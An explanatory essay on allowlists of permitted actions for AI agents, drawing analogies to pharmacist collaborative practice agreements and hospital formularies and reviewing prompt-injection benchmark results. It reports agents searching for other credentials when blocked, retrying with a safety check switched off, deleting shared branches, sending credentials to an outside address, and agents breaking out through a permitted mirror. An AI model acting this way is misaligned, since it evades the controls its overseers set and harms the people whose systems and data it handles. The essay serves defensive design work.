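# Whitelisted action spaces as a safety boundary for AI agents

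## What is a list of permitted actions, and what is it meant to stop?

An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, not only by writing text. An allowlist, or whitelist, is a list of the actions an agent may take. Software refuses any action that is not on the list or refers it to a person. Computer security has used this idea for half a century, and developers of AI agents have adopted it. Part of its appeal is that a person can check the list, even though nobody can predict everything a language model will do. An office manager, for example, can read through forty permitted actions and confirm that deleting the customer database isn't one of them. It is harder to work out how much safer the list makes an agent, because that depends on what each entry actually permits, what the entries permit together, what exceptions people grant and how the list changes over time.

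### An assistant with four tools

An office assistant agent can read mail, open web pages, edit files and send messages. An employee asks it to find out what a supplier wrote about a late delivery and to let a colleague know. The assistant's language model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments (here, a mailbox search for the supplier's name). Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result to the model, which outputs another call, and the loop continues until the message has been sent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agents similarly, as models that repeatedly call tools on a person's behalf. The model only requests a tool, and the tool carries out the action, as the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains. Each request can therefore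 be checked against a list of permitted actions before the tool runs.

An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can take. Even four tools can create a large action space, because "send a message" covers every possible text to every possible address. Many agents also get external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools also increase the harm an agent can do. A model on its own can produce unsafe text, as *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out, whereas an agent with tools can change files and trigger events in other systems.

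### Refusing by default

The alternative to an allowlist is a denylist, which names the forbidden actions and permits everything else. The two differ in how they treat actions that nobody thought about. Suppose an update adds a function to the assistant's mail program that forwards whole folders, and neither list mentions it. The assistant can use the function immediately under a denylist, but under an allowlist it has to wait until somebody adds an entry.

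The classic case for basing access on permission rather than exclusion comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which calls this principle "fail-safe defaults" and lists it among eight design principles for secure systems. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, so it is safer to deny access to those objects by default. They add that an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so a user complains and somebody fixes it, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through and may go unnoticed for years in normal use.

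The second step applies less well to agents than the first, because a blocked agent may try something else instead of complaining as an employee would. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its programming agent, describes one case in which the agent met an authentication error and began searching for other credentials, and another in which a safety check failed and the agent retried with the check switched off. So a refusal is only safe if the alternatives also go through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" covers this too, by requiring a check on every access to every object. As a backstop, auto mode stops the agent and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

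Denylists survive because they are convenient. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, shows the instructor's personal configuration, which allows every shell command except about twenty that are well known to be disastrous. The instructor tells students not to start with this setup, because a denylist blocks only the commands it matches. The instructor also relies on saved copies of the work and on reviewing changes. This approach is reasonable on one expert's laptop but too risky for an assistant with access to a company's mail.

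The allowlist should be only as long as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege allows. Under that principle, every program and user holds only the permissions the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. But an agent's job changes from one request to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. No developer can settle an agent's permissions in advance, as they can for a phone app that does a fixed set of things.

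If *N*(*t*) is the set of actions that task *t* needs, a fixed list *L* that never obstructs the work must contain *N*(*t*) for every task anyone might set. During any single task, the agent is therefore also allowed to take every action in *L* outside *N*(*t*). For a general office assistant, these extra actions make up most of the list.

### The rule and what it leaves out

In its simplest form the rule is:

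*a* runs only if *a* ∈ *L*

where *a* is the requested action and *L* the permitted set. ("Only if", because some other control may still stop a listed action.) The difficulty is in deciding what counts as one action. If the entries are names of tools, then "send a message" is a single *a*, and four things about the call drop out of the decision.

A list that names only tools leaves out their arguments, so a message to a colleague and a message to a competitor count as the same entry. Surapani and colleagues say that lists of tools reduce the number of tools but leave each one "broadly empowered". They want an email tool to separate drafts from sent mail and internal recipients from external ones.

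A list of permitted actions also leaves out the state of the world. An agent allowed to "edit files in the project folder" could change the payroll file if the folder contains a link to it. The UT Austin slides use nearly the same example, in which the name is inside the permitted folder but the object it refers to is outside.

The formula also leaves out earlier actions, although reading a confidential file and then sending an email can do harm that neither step does alone. Finally, it leaves out purpose. An email with one customer's data in it may be what this task requires, or the data may have come from a different task by mistake, and the tool call can look identical in both cases.

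A fuller rule would be a condition *P*(*a*, *x*, *s*, *h*, *g*), where *x* is the arguments, *s* the state of the world, *h* the history of earlier actions and *g* the goal the person set. The plain list is the special case in which only the action *a* matters. Each further variable brings the rule closer to what people want but makes it harder to write correctly. Even arguments are hard to constrain. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that patterns meant to constrain the arguments of a shell command are fragile, because the same request can be written in many ways. The product lets users forbid a call or require a prompt based on one parameter's value, but it doesn't let them approve a call that way, because one acceptable value does not establish that the whole call is safe.

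### Where the check runs

Something other than the model must apply the rule. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why with a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, where an attacker can concentrate on the remaining 1%. Yet many agents have no guard except the model. *AgentSecBench* (2026) observes that the line between trusted and untrusted material is often just prose in a prompt, and that the model receives all of it as text.

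*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared written instructions with software enforcement on 200 tasks, using tools from two domains, only one of which was authorized. With no guidance, Qwen 2.5 7B chose an unauthorized tool in 48.5% of tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68.5%. When the prompt listed the authorized tools and forbade the rest, the rates fell to 37.0% for Qwen and 11.5% for Claude. The instruction helped Claude much more than Qwen, but both still chose unauthorized tools. When software removed those tools before the model received its list, the rate was zero for both models, which was guaranteed because a model can't pick a tool that isn't there.

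Those are small models by the standards of late 2026, and newer agents stray less. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested current coding agents on boundaries such as a service route marked "do not use". When a gate enforced the boundaries, the agents tried to cross them in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the test service in 7 of 45 runs. Dhuri also wanted to test whether a page of written rules reduces such attempts, but a scripting error applied the gate to most of the runs needed to find out, so the question remains open. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that the effect of prompts varies by model. Some models held back once they had detected a forged claim of authority. Others went ahead, and in 25 of 509 executions the response that carried out the action also called the claim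 forged.

An enforced check blocks exactly what it specifies and nothing more. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested agents on trade documents with protected fields. When the rule protecting those fields appeared only in the prompt, the fields reached the model in all 105 cases. When software enforced the rule at the tool call, they reached it in none of 105, but sensitive values outside the named fields still got through in all 7 cases.

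The agent must also be unable to change the list. Under Lee and Lee's principle, an agent is bound by policy and may draft a rule, but a person has to put the rule into force. This matters for the office assistant because it can edit files, and a list is usually a file. Claude Code stores saved approvals in a settings folder inside the user's project, and Anthropic treats that folder as protected unless the user has switched off permission prompts altogether.

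### Allowlist, sandbox and approval prompt

People often confuse allowlists, sandboxes and approval prompts, partly because one product may offer all three in the same settings file. An allowlist determines whether a tool call may start. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit what a running program can reach, typically which folders it can write to and which network addresses it can contact. An approval prompt pauses the work until a person responds.

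If the assistant is given a fifth tool that runs small scripts to convert spreadsheets, the entry "run a script" lets a script start but does not control what it does next. If the script copies files to an outside server, only a sandbox can prevent that. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which fall under the permission rules. The University of Vermont says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a rule that keeps the file-reading tool out of a folder does not by itself keep a script out. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a destructive command but cannot determine whether the user's task authorizes a particular email.

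An allowlist is a boundary when the system refuses every unlisted action. In Claude Code's manual mode, an unlisted command instead prompts the user for approval, so listing a command merely saves the user a click. The same list is then only as strong as the user's attention, and people approve most of these requests.

### Four reasons for a harmful action

Anthropic identifies four causes of dangerous actions. The first is overeagerness, where the agent pursues the user's goal past what the user would approve. For example, when asked to "clean up old branches", Claude Code once started deleting copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a private test copy. The third is prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions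 in material the agent will read, such as a message or a document. *GreyZone* (2026) describes these instructions as attempts to redirect the agent by a source with no authority to instruct it. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic argues that the defense in all four cases is to block the action, whatever caused it. An advantage of controlling actions is that nobody has to diagnose the motive first. However, a list of permitted actions blocks only actions that are not on it, and the four causes differ in how often they lead to such actions.

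A list of permitted actions works best against prompt injection. If the assistant has no tool for sending messages outside the firm, no hidden instruction in a supplier's email can make it send one, however clever the wording. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that the damage scales with the authority the agent has when it is compromised. A list protects only partly against overeagerness, because it stops an agent from using a new tool or a stray credential but not from overusing a permitted tool. It helps least with honest mistakes, in which the agent usually chooses the right tool but the wrong file or recipient.

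Misalignment is the hardest to judge. A list blocks the same actions whatever the model's goals, but a model with harmful goals can still use everything in *L*. In its account of auto mode, Anthropic wrote that it did not "currently see this in practice". That was before July 2026, when, according to Lee and Lee, OpenAI agents without direct internet access turned a permitted software mirror into a channel for communicating with one another, then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Whether this was misalignment or large-scale overeagerness, it began with a permitted entry.

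The four causes also omit misuse by the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* includes it, whether malicious or careless, and describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. Because the instruction came from the user, a defense that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work in this case, which means keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing request whatever the intent behind it.

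Medicine delegated decisions by list long before software agents existed. A formulary is a maintained list of the drugs that may be used in a hospital, health plan or programme, and a written protocol specifies which drug decisions a pharmacist may make on a prescriber's behalf. Because a list of single drugs doesn't cover combinations, an interaction check compares a new prescription with the drugs the patient already takes and warns of any that are known to be dangerous together.

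## How do the lists that pharmacists work under say what is allowed?

A patient who starts a blood-pressure drug may need several changes of dose before it works. Ordinarily, a pharmacist who thinks the dose is too low sends the prescriber a recommendation, and nothing changes until the prescriber acts on it. Under collaborative drug therapy management, a prescriber, usually a physician, signs a written agreement that lets a pharmacist start, change or stop specified drug treatment for the prescriber's patients without that wait. This document is usually called a collaborative practice agreement, although *Advancing Team-Based Care Through Collaborative Practice Agreements*, a guide from the US public health agency CDC, lists six other names. In August 2023, Delaware became the last of the 50 states to allow such agreements, according to the pharmacist Howell.

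An agreement adds to a pharmacist's ordinary powers. It doesn't need to cover screening people for high blood pressure, looking for problems in a patient's drug treatment or teaching patients about their drugs, because pharmacists can already do these things. It can't give the pharmacist more authority than the prescriber has. Washington limits the delegated authority to the prescriber's current practice, so a dermatologist who treats only skin disease could not delegate the management of blood thinners.

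### State rules, field by field

State law determines which details an agreement must contain, and states differ widely. California requires none, according to NASTAD's *Pharmacists’ Authority to Initiate PrEP and PEP*, a state-by-state survey from an association of HIV program directors. The Washington Administrative Code's *Collaborative drug therapy agreements* (2020), the Florida Statutes' *Collaborative pharmacy practice for chronic health conditions* (2025) and the Iowa Administrative Code's *Collaborative pharmacy practice* (2025) all require much more detail.

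| Field | Washington | Florida | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | The prescriber and every pharmacist, by name | A physician and a pharmacist with a state certificate | Pharmacists and prescribers, by name or category |
| Patients | No field in the rule | Each patient, by name | No separate field |
| Diagnoses | Types of disease | Each chronic condition, from a state list | No separate field |
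| Drugs | Drugs or drug categories, and whether the pharmacist may start or change them | Specific drugs for each patient | Drug name, class or category, where applicable |
| How to decide | Procedures, decision criteria or a plan | No field | A protocol, formulary or clinical guideline |
| Laboratory tests | No field | Circumstances in which the pharmacist may order tests | No separate field |
| Reporting | A plan for feedback to the prescriber on specific decisions | Events that require notice to the physician, and how soon | A process for monitoring compliance and patients' outcomes |
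| Records | Documentation of decisions | Patient records for five years | The agreement itself, open to inspection |
| Expiry | Two years | Two years unless renewed | Review every two years |

Florida's version is the narrowest. It pairs named patients with named drugs, so a pharmacist's authority to manage a drug for one patient does not by itself extend to another. Agreements can cover only health conditions on a closed list. The statute names six, and the Florida Administrative Code's *Collaborative Practice Certification* (2020) adds six more, including hypertension. No agreement can let a pharmacist start a patient on a controlled substance or change a drug that another prescriber ordered.

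Few Florida pharmacists have taken this up. Florida had 39,486 licensed pharmacists in the 2023–24 fiscal year, and 87 of them gained the certificate that year, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). Washington had more than 33,000 agreements on file in 2018, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The Florida figure covers only one year's new certificates, while Washington's covers all agreements on file, and Florida's law dates only from 2020. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Florida's conditions deter pharmacists. The 20-hour course and compulsory insurance may deter them as much as having to name every patient and drug.

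An empty field in the table doesn't always show whether a pharmacist is free to act, because the answer may be in a document other than the rule. Washington's rule has no field for laboratory tests because pharmacists there don't need an agreement to order them. The Washington Administrative Code's *Monitoring of drug therapy by pharmacist* already counts ordering tests as part of monitoring a patient's treatment. The rule also has no field for patients, but the state's form for reviewing each agreement does, as the Pharmacy Quality Assurance Commission's *Guidance on Collaborative Drug Therapy Agreements (CDTAs)* (2024) shows.

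Washington also treats any change to the written protocol as a new agreement. The pharmacists must sign again, followed by the prescriber, so nobody can add a drug without their signatures. Iowa instead requires each pharmacist to attest to having read and understood the agreement before acting under it.

The Alaska Administrative Code's *Pharmacist collaborative practice authority* also requires prescribers to review the pharmacist's decisions at least every three months and to receive each patient record. This can catch a poor decision that the agreement allowed. The state itself checks less than it used to. NASTAD's survey describes an earlier rule that required the Board of Pharmacy to approve an agreement before it took effect, but the current text requires the pharmacist only to submit it.

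Agreements also need to cover when the pharmacist hands the patient back to the physician. Under the American College of Clinical Pharmacy's *Clinical Pharmacist Collaborative Practice Agreement Template* (2025), the pharmacist must contact the physician directly about a critical laboratory result, a serious drug reaction, a new undiagnosed condition or anything else the pharmacist judges to warrant it. The pharmacist's authority ends automatically if the pharmacist's license lapses, the physician dies or either of them changes employer. In CDC's sample wording, the prescriber can also override the agreement for one patient without affecting the others.

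### A protocol for one blood-pressure drug

Adjusting a blood-pressure drug is a standard use of these agreements, and one that requires an agreement in Washington, according to the Washington State Department of Health (2022). Suppose a physician lets a pharmacist adjust lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for one patient with hypertension. Lisinopril can raise the level of potassium in the blood and impair the kidneys, so the protocol has to include blood tests. With an illustrative goal, doses and laboratory limits, it might read as follows:

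1. Starting condition: the patient's average blood pressure has been above 140/90 for two months in a row, the patient takes the drug as prescribed, and the patient reports no side effect that needs investigation.
2. Permitted step: the pharmacist may raise the daily dose from 10 mg to 20 mg and, if the starting condition holds again later, from 20 mg to 40 mg.
3. Laboratory limit: two weeks after each increase, the pharmacist checks potassium and creatinine, a marker of kidney function. If potassium is above 5.5 mmol/L or creatinine has risen by more than 30%, the pharmacist makes no further increase and calls the physician.
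4. Stopping rule: the pharmacist stops raising the dose once blood pressure has been at the goal for two visits in a row. If the patient reaches 40 mg and is still above the goal, the physician takes over. The patient also goes back to the physician if a repeated reading is above 180/110, or if its upper figure is below 100.

The structure comes from published trial protocols. The two-month trigger and the emergency readings come from *Home and Online Management and Evaluation of Blood Pressure (HOME BP)*. The other two starting conditions and the two-week blood test come from *The effectiveness of health coaching, home blood pressure monitoring, and home-titration*. *Effect of multidisciplinary intensive targeted care in improving diabetes mellitus outcomes* also requires kidney tests after an increase in this type of drug. The two visits at the goal come from *Improving hypertension management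 through pharmacist prescribing*, which describes the design of a trial in rural Alberta.

Delegates who follow the same steps can have very different amounts of power. In HOME BP, software recommends a change that the prescriber and patient chose in advance, and the prescriber decides whether to make it. In the Alberta trial, pharmacists changed the treatment themselves and sent the physician a fax.

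The lisinopril protocol contains every variable in the fuller rule *P*(*a*, *x*, *s*, *h*, *g*). The action *a* is a dose increase, and its arguments *x* are the drug and the new dose. The state *s* includes the blood results, the history *h* includes the earlier readings and doses, and the goal *g* is to control this patient's hypertension. So one can write a permission that depends on all five variables, at least for one drug and one patient.

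But pharmacists apply this rule to their own conduct, and no software has to confirm that the conditions hold. Some conditions would be hard for software to check, such as whether a side effect needs investigation. Many agreements are looser than this example. CDC's sample wording lets the pharmacist change drugs "if appropriate, based on current literature and clinical judgment", and the American College of Clinical Pharmacy's template expressly permits departures from treatment guidelines. Michigan and Wisconsin let physicians delegate without any treatment protocol. Prescribers can accept loose wording because they delegate to a trained person who can lose a license.

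### The fields an agent's entry lacks

An office assistant's list might contain the entry "send a message" and nothing else. The lisinopril agreement covers much more:

| Field | Lisinopril agreement | Agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | One named pharmacist | Any agent that runs with this list |
| Action | Raise a dose | Send a message |
| Limits on the action | Lisinopril only, from 10 mg to 20 mg to 40 mg | None |
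| Who is affected | One named patient | Anyone with an address |
| Purpose | Hypertension | None |
| Conditions beforehand | High readings, drug taken as prescribed, no worrying side effect | None |
| Check afterwards | Blood test at two weeks | None |
| When to hand back | Abnormal results, extreme readings, top dose reached | None |
| Notice and records | The physician learns of each change | None |
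| Expiry | Two years | None |

Some of this may exist elsewhere in the agent's software, such as a log that records each call or rules that block certain parameter values. As with Washington's missing laboratory field, the entry doesn't show the whole arrangement. A reviewer who sees only "send a message" on the list can't tell from it whether any other limit exists.

Some of the missing fields are easier to add than others. Software can easily enforce an expiry date, a list of permitted recipients or a maximum number of messages per day. Purpose is much harder to enforce because the tool call often doesn't show it. The handback rule is somewhere in between. A developer can require the agent to stop after an error or when a recipient is new, but a rule to stop whenever "something seems wrong" relies on the model to recognize that.

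The check afterwards is the part of these lists that applies least well to AI agents. A blood test at two weeks is useful because a rise in potassium usually shows up before it does serious harm, and the pharmacist or physician can then lower the dose. An agent can't take back an email that a competitor has already read, so for actions like that, the only protection is the conditions that must be met beforehand.

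### One prescriber or a whole state

A collaborative practice agreement depends on a particular prescriber choosing to delegate. Under a statewide protocol, the state authorizes every pharmacist who meets its conditions to provide a certain treatment, so no individual prescriber has to sign. NASTAD reports that Colorado has a protocol for drugs that prevent HIV infection, and any pharmacist there who has completed an approved course may prescribe them.

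Some states limit how much a pharmacist may prescribe under this kind of permission. In Arkansas, a pharmacist may prescribe 30 to 60 days of HIV prevention drugs for use before possible exposure, or one 28-day course after exposure, and must inform the patient's primary care provider. California limits the supply for use before exposure to 90 days in two years. A pharmacist may exceed that limit only if the patient receives the recommended tests and follow-up, the pharmacy keeps records and the primary care provider is notified. California regulates these drugs in some detail but leaves the contents of collaborative practice agreements to the people who sign them.

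Alongside its agreements, Florida keeps a list of drugs that any pharmacist may order, which the Florida Senate analysis reproduces. Pharmacists may order ibuprofen for minor pain or menstrual cramps, for up to six days, if the patient has no history of peptic ulcer. They may order a salicylic and lactic acid treatment for warts, but not for children under two or for patients with diabetes or poor circulation. They may also order skin preparations containing up to 2.5% hydrocortisone.

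These entries name no patient and no supervising physician, so each has to include its own safeguards. The ulcer condition, for instance, replaces a check that a physician who knew the patient's history might otherwise make. This also helps explain why the list consists mostly of mild drugs, many of them available without a prescription. Similarly, a software company that ships a default allowlist to all its customers doesn't know whose mail or files the agent will handle. That allowlist should permit less than a list that one office writes for one job, and attach more conditions to what it permits.

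The distinction is less clear in practice. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, pharmacists in that state use agreements for vaccinations, some birth control, an emergency treatment for opioid overdose and antibiotics for urinary tract infections. These services are more like what a statewide protocol covers than like managing one patient's chronic disease. The Washington State House of Representatives' bill *HB 2116* (2024) proposed a state list of drugs that pharmacists could prescribe without an agreement.

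### How a hospital adds a drug to its formulary

A hospital formulary applies to prescribers as well as pharmacists. Early formularies were little more than lists of the drugs in stock, but modern ones also include rules on how to use each drug. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) describes how hospitals should manage formularies. ASHP is the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists, and the committee typically includes physicians, pharmacists, nurses and administrators.

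The process starts when a clinician asks the committee to add a drug. The clinician must complete the request without help from the manufacturer and disclose any financial ties to drug companies. Committee members disclose theirs too, and some hospitals bar members with a conflict from voting on the drug.

The committee then receives a written review in a standard format. Reviewers must support each statement with a reference or label it as a conclusion from the evidence, and they must identify opinion as opinion. Randomized trials and meta-analyses should be the main basis for the decision where they exist. Ciccarello and colleagues advise "utmost caution" with material prepared by the manufacturer. The review also covers practical dangers, such as a name that looks or sounds like another drug's, which could lead a nurse to pick up the wrong one.

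The committee then compares the new drug with similar drugs. If it is as safe and effective as one already on the formulary, the committee can choose by cost, including the cost of giving the drug and monitoring the patient. The committee should also review each class of drugs at regular intervals, including drugs that are not on the formulary. Reviewing a drug in isolation could show that it works, but not whether the hospital needs another drug that does the same thing.

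The committee can reject the drug, add it or add it with restrictions. It may limit ordering to one specialty, such as allowing only oncologists to order chemotherapy, or limit where a drug is available. Neuromuscular blockers, which paralyze the muscles, including those used for breathing, may be available only in operating rooms and critical care areas, where staff have the skills and equipment to use them safely. The committee may also require that the patient meet set criteria, such as a particular diagnosis, or that a medical director approve each use. Restrictions can also vary by dose. At the hospital in *Formulary Reconciliation*, a single active ingredient could have several lines on the formulary, because each formulation or dose had its own status.

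Ciccarello and colleagues recommend a further check 6 to 12 months after the hospital adds a drug, especially if the drug carries a risk of misuse or side effects. They also want the electronic health record to show restrictions when a physician prescribes a drug. This is harder when a restriction exists only as free text, which a physician can read but software can't reliably enforce. In *Formulary Reconciliation*, the hospital's system had three categories (formulary, non-formulary and restricted) and a free-text field to explain the restriction.

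A tool often gets onto an agent's allowlist because a user clicked "always allow" in the middle of a task. Nobody compares it with the tools already on the list or checks six months later how the agent has used it. A company could borrow most of the hospital process for its riskier tools. For example, where a hospital lists each dose separately, the company could set separate permissions for drafts, internal mail and external mail, as Surapani and colleagues recommend.

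Formularies are a weaker model for AI agents' whitelists in one respect, because hospitals also use them to save money. A drug may be absent only because an equivalent is cheaper. In *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making*, Schiff, Galanter and colleagues (2012) argue that cost containment has received considerable attention while the role of formularies in guiding sensible drug use remains underdeveloped. They offer a checklist to make the committee's evaluations more consistent. These mixed aims are one reason every formulary needs a way to request drugs that are not on it.

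### Whether patients do better

CDC judges that there is strong evidence that blood pressure, blood glucose and cholesterol improve when pharmacists join a patient's care team. But the pharmacist's role on the team is often to give advice. The systematic review *Involving community pharmacists in interprofessional collaboration in primary care* includes four trials in which the pharmacist reviewed the patient's drugs and made recommendations to a physician. Two were nine-month US studies of blood pressure, with 169 and 179 patients, that randomized groups of patients. The other two were six-month randomized trials, one of 159 patients with abnormal blood lipids in Jordan and one of 132 patients with hypertension in Japan. Such trials test whether pharmacists give good advice, not what happens when a pharmacist acts alone within a list.

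Studies of "pharmacist prescribing" can have the same limitation. *Collaborative pharmacist prescribing in community heart failure clinics* describes a service in which a pharmacist drew up plans for starting and increasing heart failure drugs, using agreed limits on blood pressure and heart rate. A cardiology trainee still approved each plan and issued the prescriptions. The pharmacist had 17 years of experience with heart failure. The study compared patients before and after the service began, without randomizing them, so other changes in care over the same period could have affected the result.

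Pharmacists in the Alberta trial changed treatment themselves, but they also had a hotline to hypertension experts and saw patients every four weeks until blood pressure was under control. The comparison with usual care therefore measures the combined effect of all three. A comparison in Florida would have the same problem, because the written agreement comes with a license, a 20-hour course, further training every two years and a physician to call. The few pharmacists who obtain the certificate also choose to do so, and may be more skilled or more careful than their colleagues.

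None of these studies isolated the effect of the list itself. To do that, researchers would have to give equally trained pharmacists broad or narrow agreements and keep the follow-up the same. The results therefore can't predict how safe an AI agent would be under a pharmacist's protocol, because the agent would have the list but not the license or training, and there would be a follow-up visit only if somebody arranged one.

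## How much of an agent's risk does a list remove?

Software can enforce an agent's list of allowed actions, whereas a pharmacist can still change a drug that a written agreement doesn't cover. If a program checks every tool call against the list, the agent can't take an action that isn't on it, whether the agent has misread the task, obeyed a hidden instruction or developed a goal of its own. Training a model to behave well doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes bad attempts rarer. How much risk the list removes depends on whether the check works this way and on how much harm the agent can do with the actions it still has.

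### Conditions for the guarantee

Let ⟦*e*⟧ stand for everything that an entry *e* in fact permits. The agent's reach under a list *L* is the union of these sets:

*A*(*L*) = ⋃ ⟦*e*⟧, over all *e* ∈ *L*

The guarantee that nothing outside *A*(*L*) happens fails if the agent has any route to the outside world that skips the check, and many products leave such routes open. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks that let developers choose an agent's tools but, by default, do not authorize each call. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, compared coding tools and found that Claude Code enforced the tool list in an agent's definition file, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro did little or nothing to enforce one. Those four products may have other controls, such as a sandbox, but the list alone does not reliably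 stop the agent from using other tools.

The code that performs the check must also be free of flaws that an agent could exploit. In the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents, the software proxy that was their only way out had such a flaw. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) uses this example to argue for a much smaller enforcer. Alhindi runs agents on seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines with machine-checked proofs that it enforces its access limits. The proofs assume that the hardware works and the system starts up correctly. They cover only particular configurations and do not cover Alhindi's prototype. The prototype's security also depends on the tools, the device drivers and whoever writes the list.

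Some lists allow an action only when certain facts are true, such as "send the message only after the user has confirmed the recipient". The guarantee fails if an attacker can forge those facts. If text in a supplier's email can mark the recipient as confirmed, the agent can send the message without the user's confirmation.

Finally, the author has to know what each entry permits. The software enforces *A*(*L*) as it is, and an author who misjudges ⟦*e*⟧ will believe that the list excludes actions it allows. The system will not report the error, because every check will work as designed.

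### Giving an agent only the tools it needs

Even a perfect check does not stop harmful actions inside *A*(*L*). Most attempts to measure this remaining risk use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It gives an agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill or summarizing a chat channel, in one of four simulated settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with mail, calendar and files. The benchmark plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the tools return, then separately scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded. The results therefore concern prompt injection, the threat that lists handle best, and provide little evidence about honest mistakes.

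Alhindi's test from November 2026 is among the newest. For each task, the agent had only the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution uses, and the kernel blocked all others. In the earlier notation, this makes *L* equal to *N*(*t*), the set of actions the task needs, which is the best that a list of tool names can do. Alhindi ran 249 combinations of task and attack from the banking and Slack settings three times each with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

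Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs when the agent could call every function and in 7% when it could call only those the task needed. The restricted agent tried 2,095 times to call functions outside that set, and the kernel blocked every call. With the restriction, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58% without an attack and from 46% to 43% with one. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the test without attacks had only 37 tasks, too few to rule out a real drop. Some drop is plausible, because the model still received descriptions of every function and sometimes chose one that the kernel blocked.

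The 7% partly reflects how unreliably the model carries out attacks. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded without limits, the kernel stopped 233, and another 90 failed under the narrow list for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the injected instruction. Alhindi therefore ran a harsher test, in which a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker's goal required. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions allowed and in 67 with the narrow list.

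About 27% of these attacks needed only functions that the user's task also needed. This is a better estimate of the share of attacks that an ideal list of tool names would still allow, at least in these two settings. A real list would probably allow more, because its author has to choose the functions before knowing the task.

About half of the attacks that still succeeded against the model used the function for sending money. The agent needed this function to pay a bill, but it paid the attacker instead. AgentDojo counts every successful attack equally, so blocking 73% of attacks doesn't necessarily prevent 73% of the losses.

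### Limiting arguments as well as tools

A rule can stop the payment to the attacker only if it covers the recipient. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover both a tool's name and its arguments. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more.

In one Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the rule-writing model proposes to permit reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model restricts posting to that account. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox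 to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call to forward it.

The hidden instruction could also mislead the rule-writing model into proposing a rule that permits the forwarding. Progent therefore passes each proposed update to a solver, a program that checks whether the updated rules permit anything the current ones do not. Updates that only remove permissions take effect immediately, while updates that add permissions need approval. For the guarantee to hold, updates that swap one permission for another must need approval too. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

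With gpt-4o as the agent, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero.

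In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to represent a careless user. The 1.0% is more impressive because the approval step blocked nothing, but it depended on a language model's judgment in writing the rules, which is not guaranteed to be good. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with an older defense from AgentDojo's developers, in which a language model picks the tools for a task in advance and software removes the rest. With that filter, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent. The filter must either remove a tool, which may break the task, or leave it unrestricted, which may let the attack succeed.

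*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an August 2026 rerun of Progent, with hand-written rules and a different setup, in which no attack succeeded. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of workspace tasks, and a competing system scored within two percentage points on both. The unfinished tasks reflect both the rules' restrictions and the model's ordinary failures.

Rules that restrict an action's arguments are only as good as their author's knowledge of which arguments to allow. "Pay only this account" works if somebody knows the account in advance. If the agent has to find the account in an invoice, the rule can't be that specific, which is one reason other systems track where each piece of data came from.

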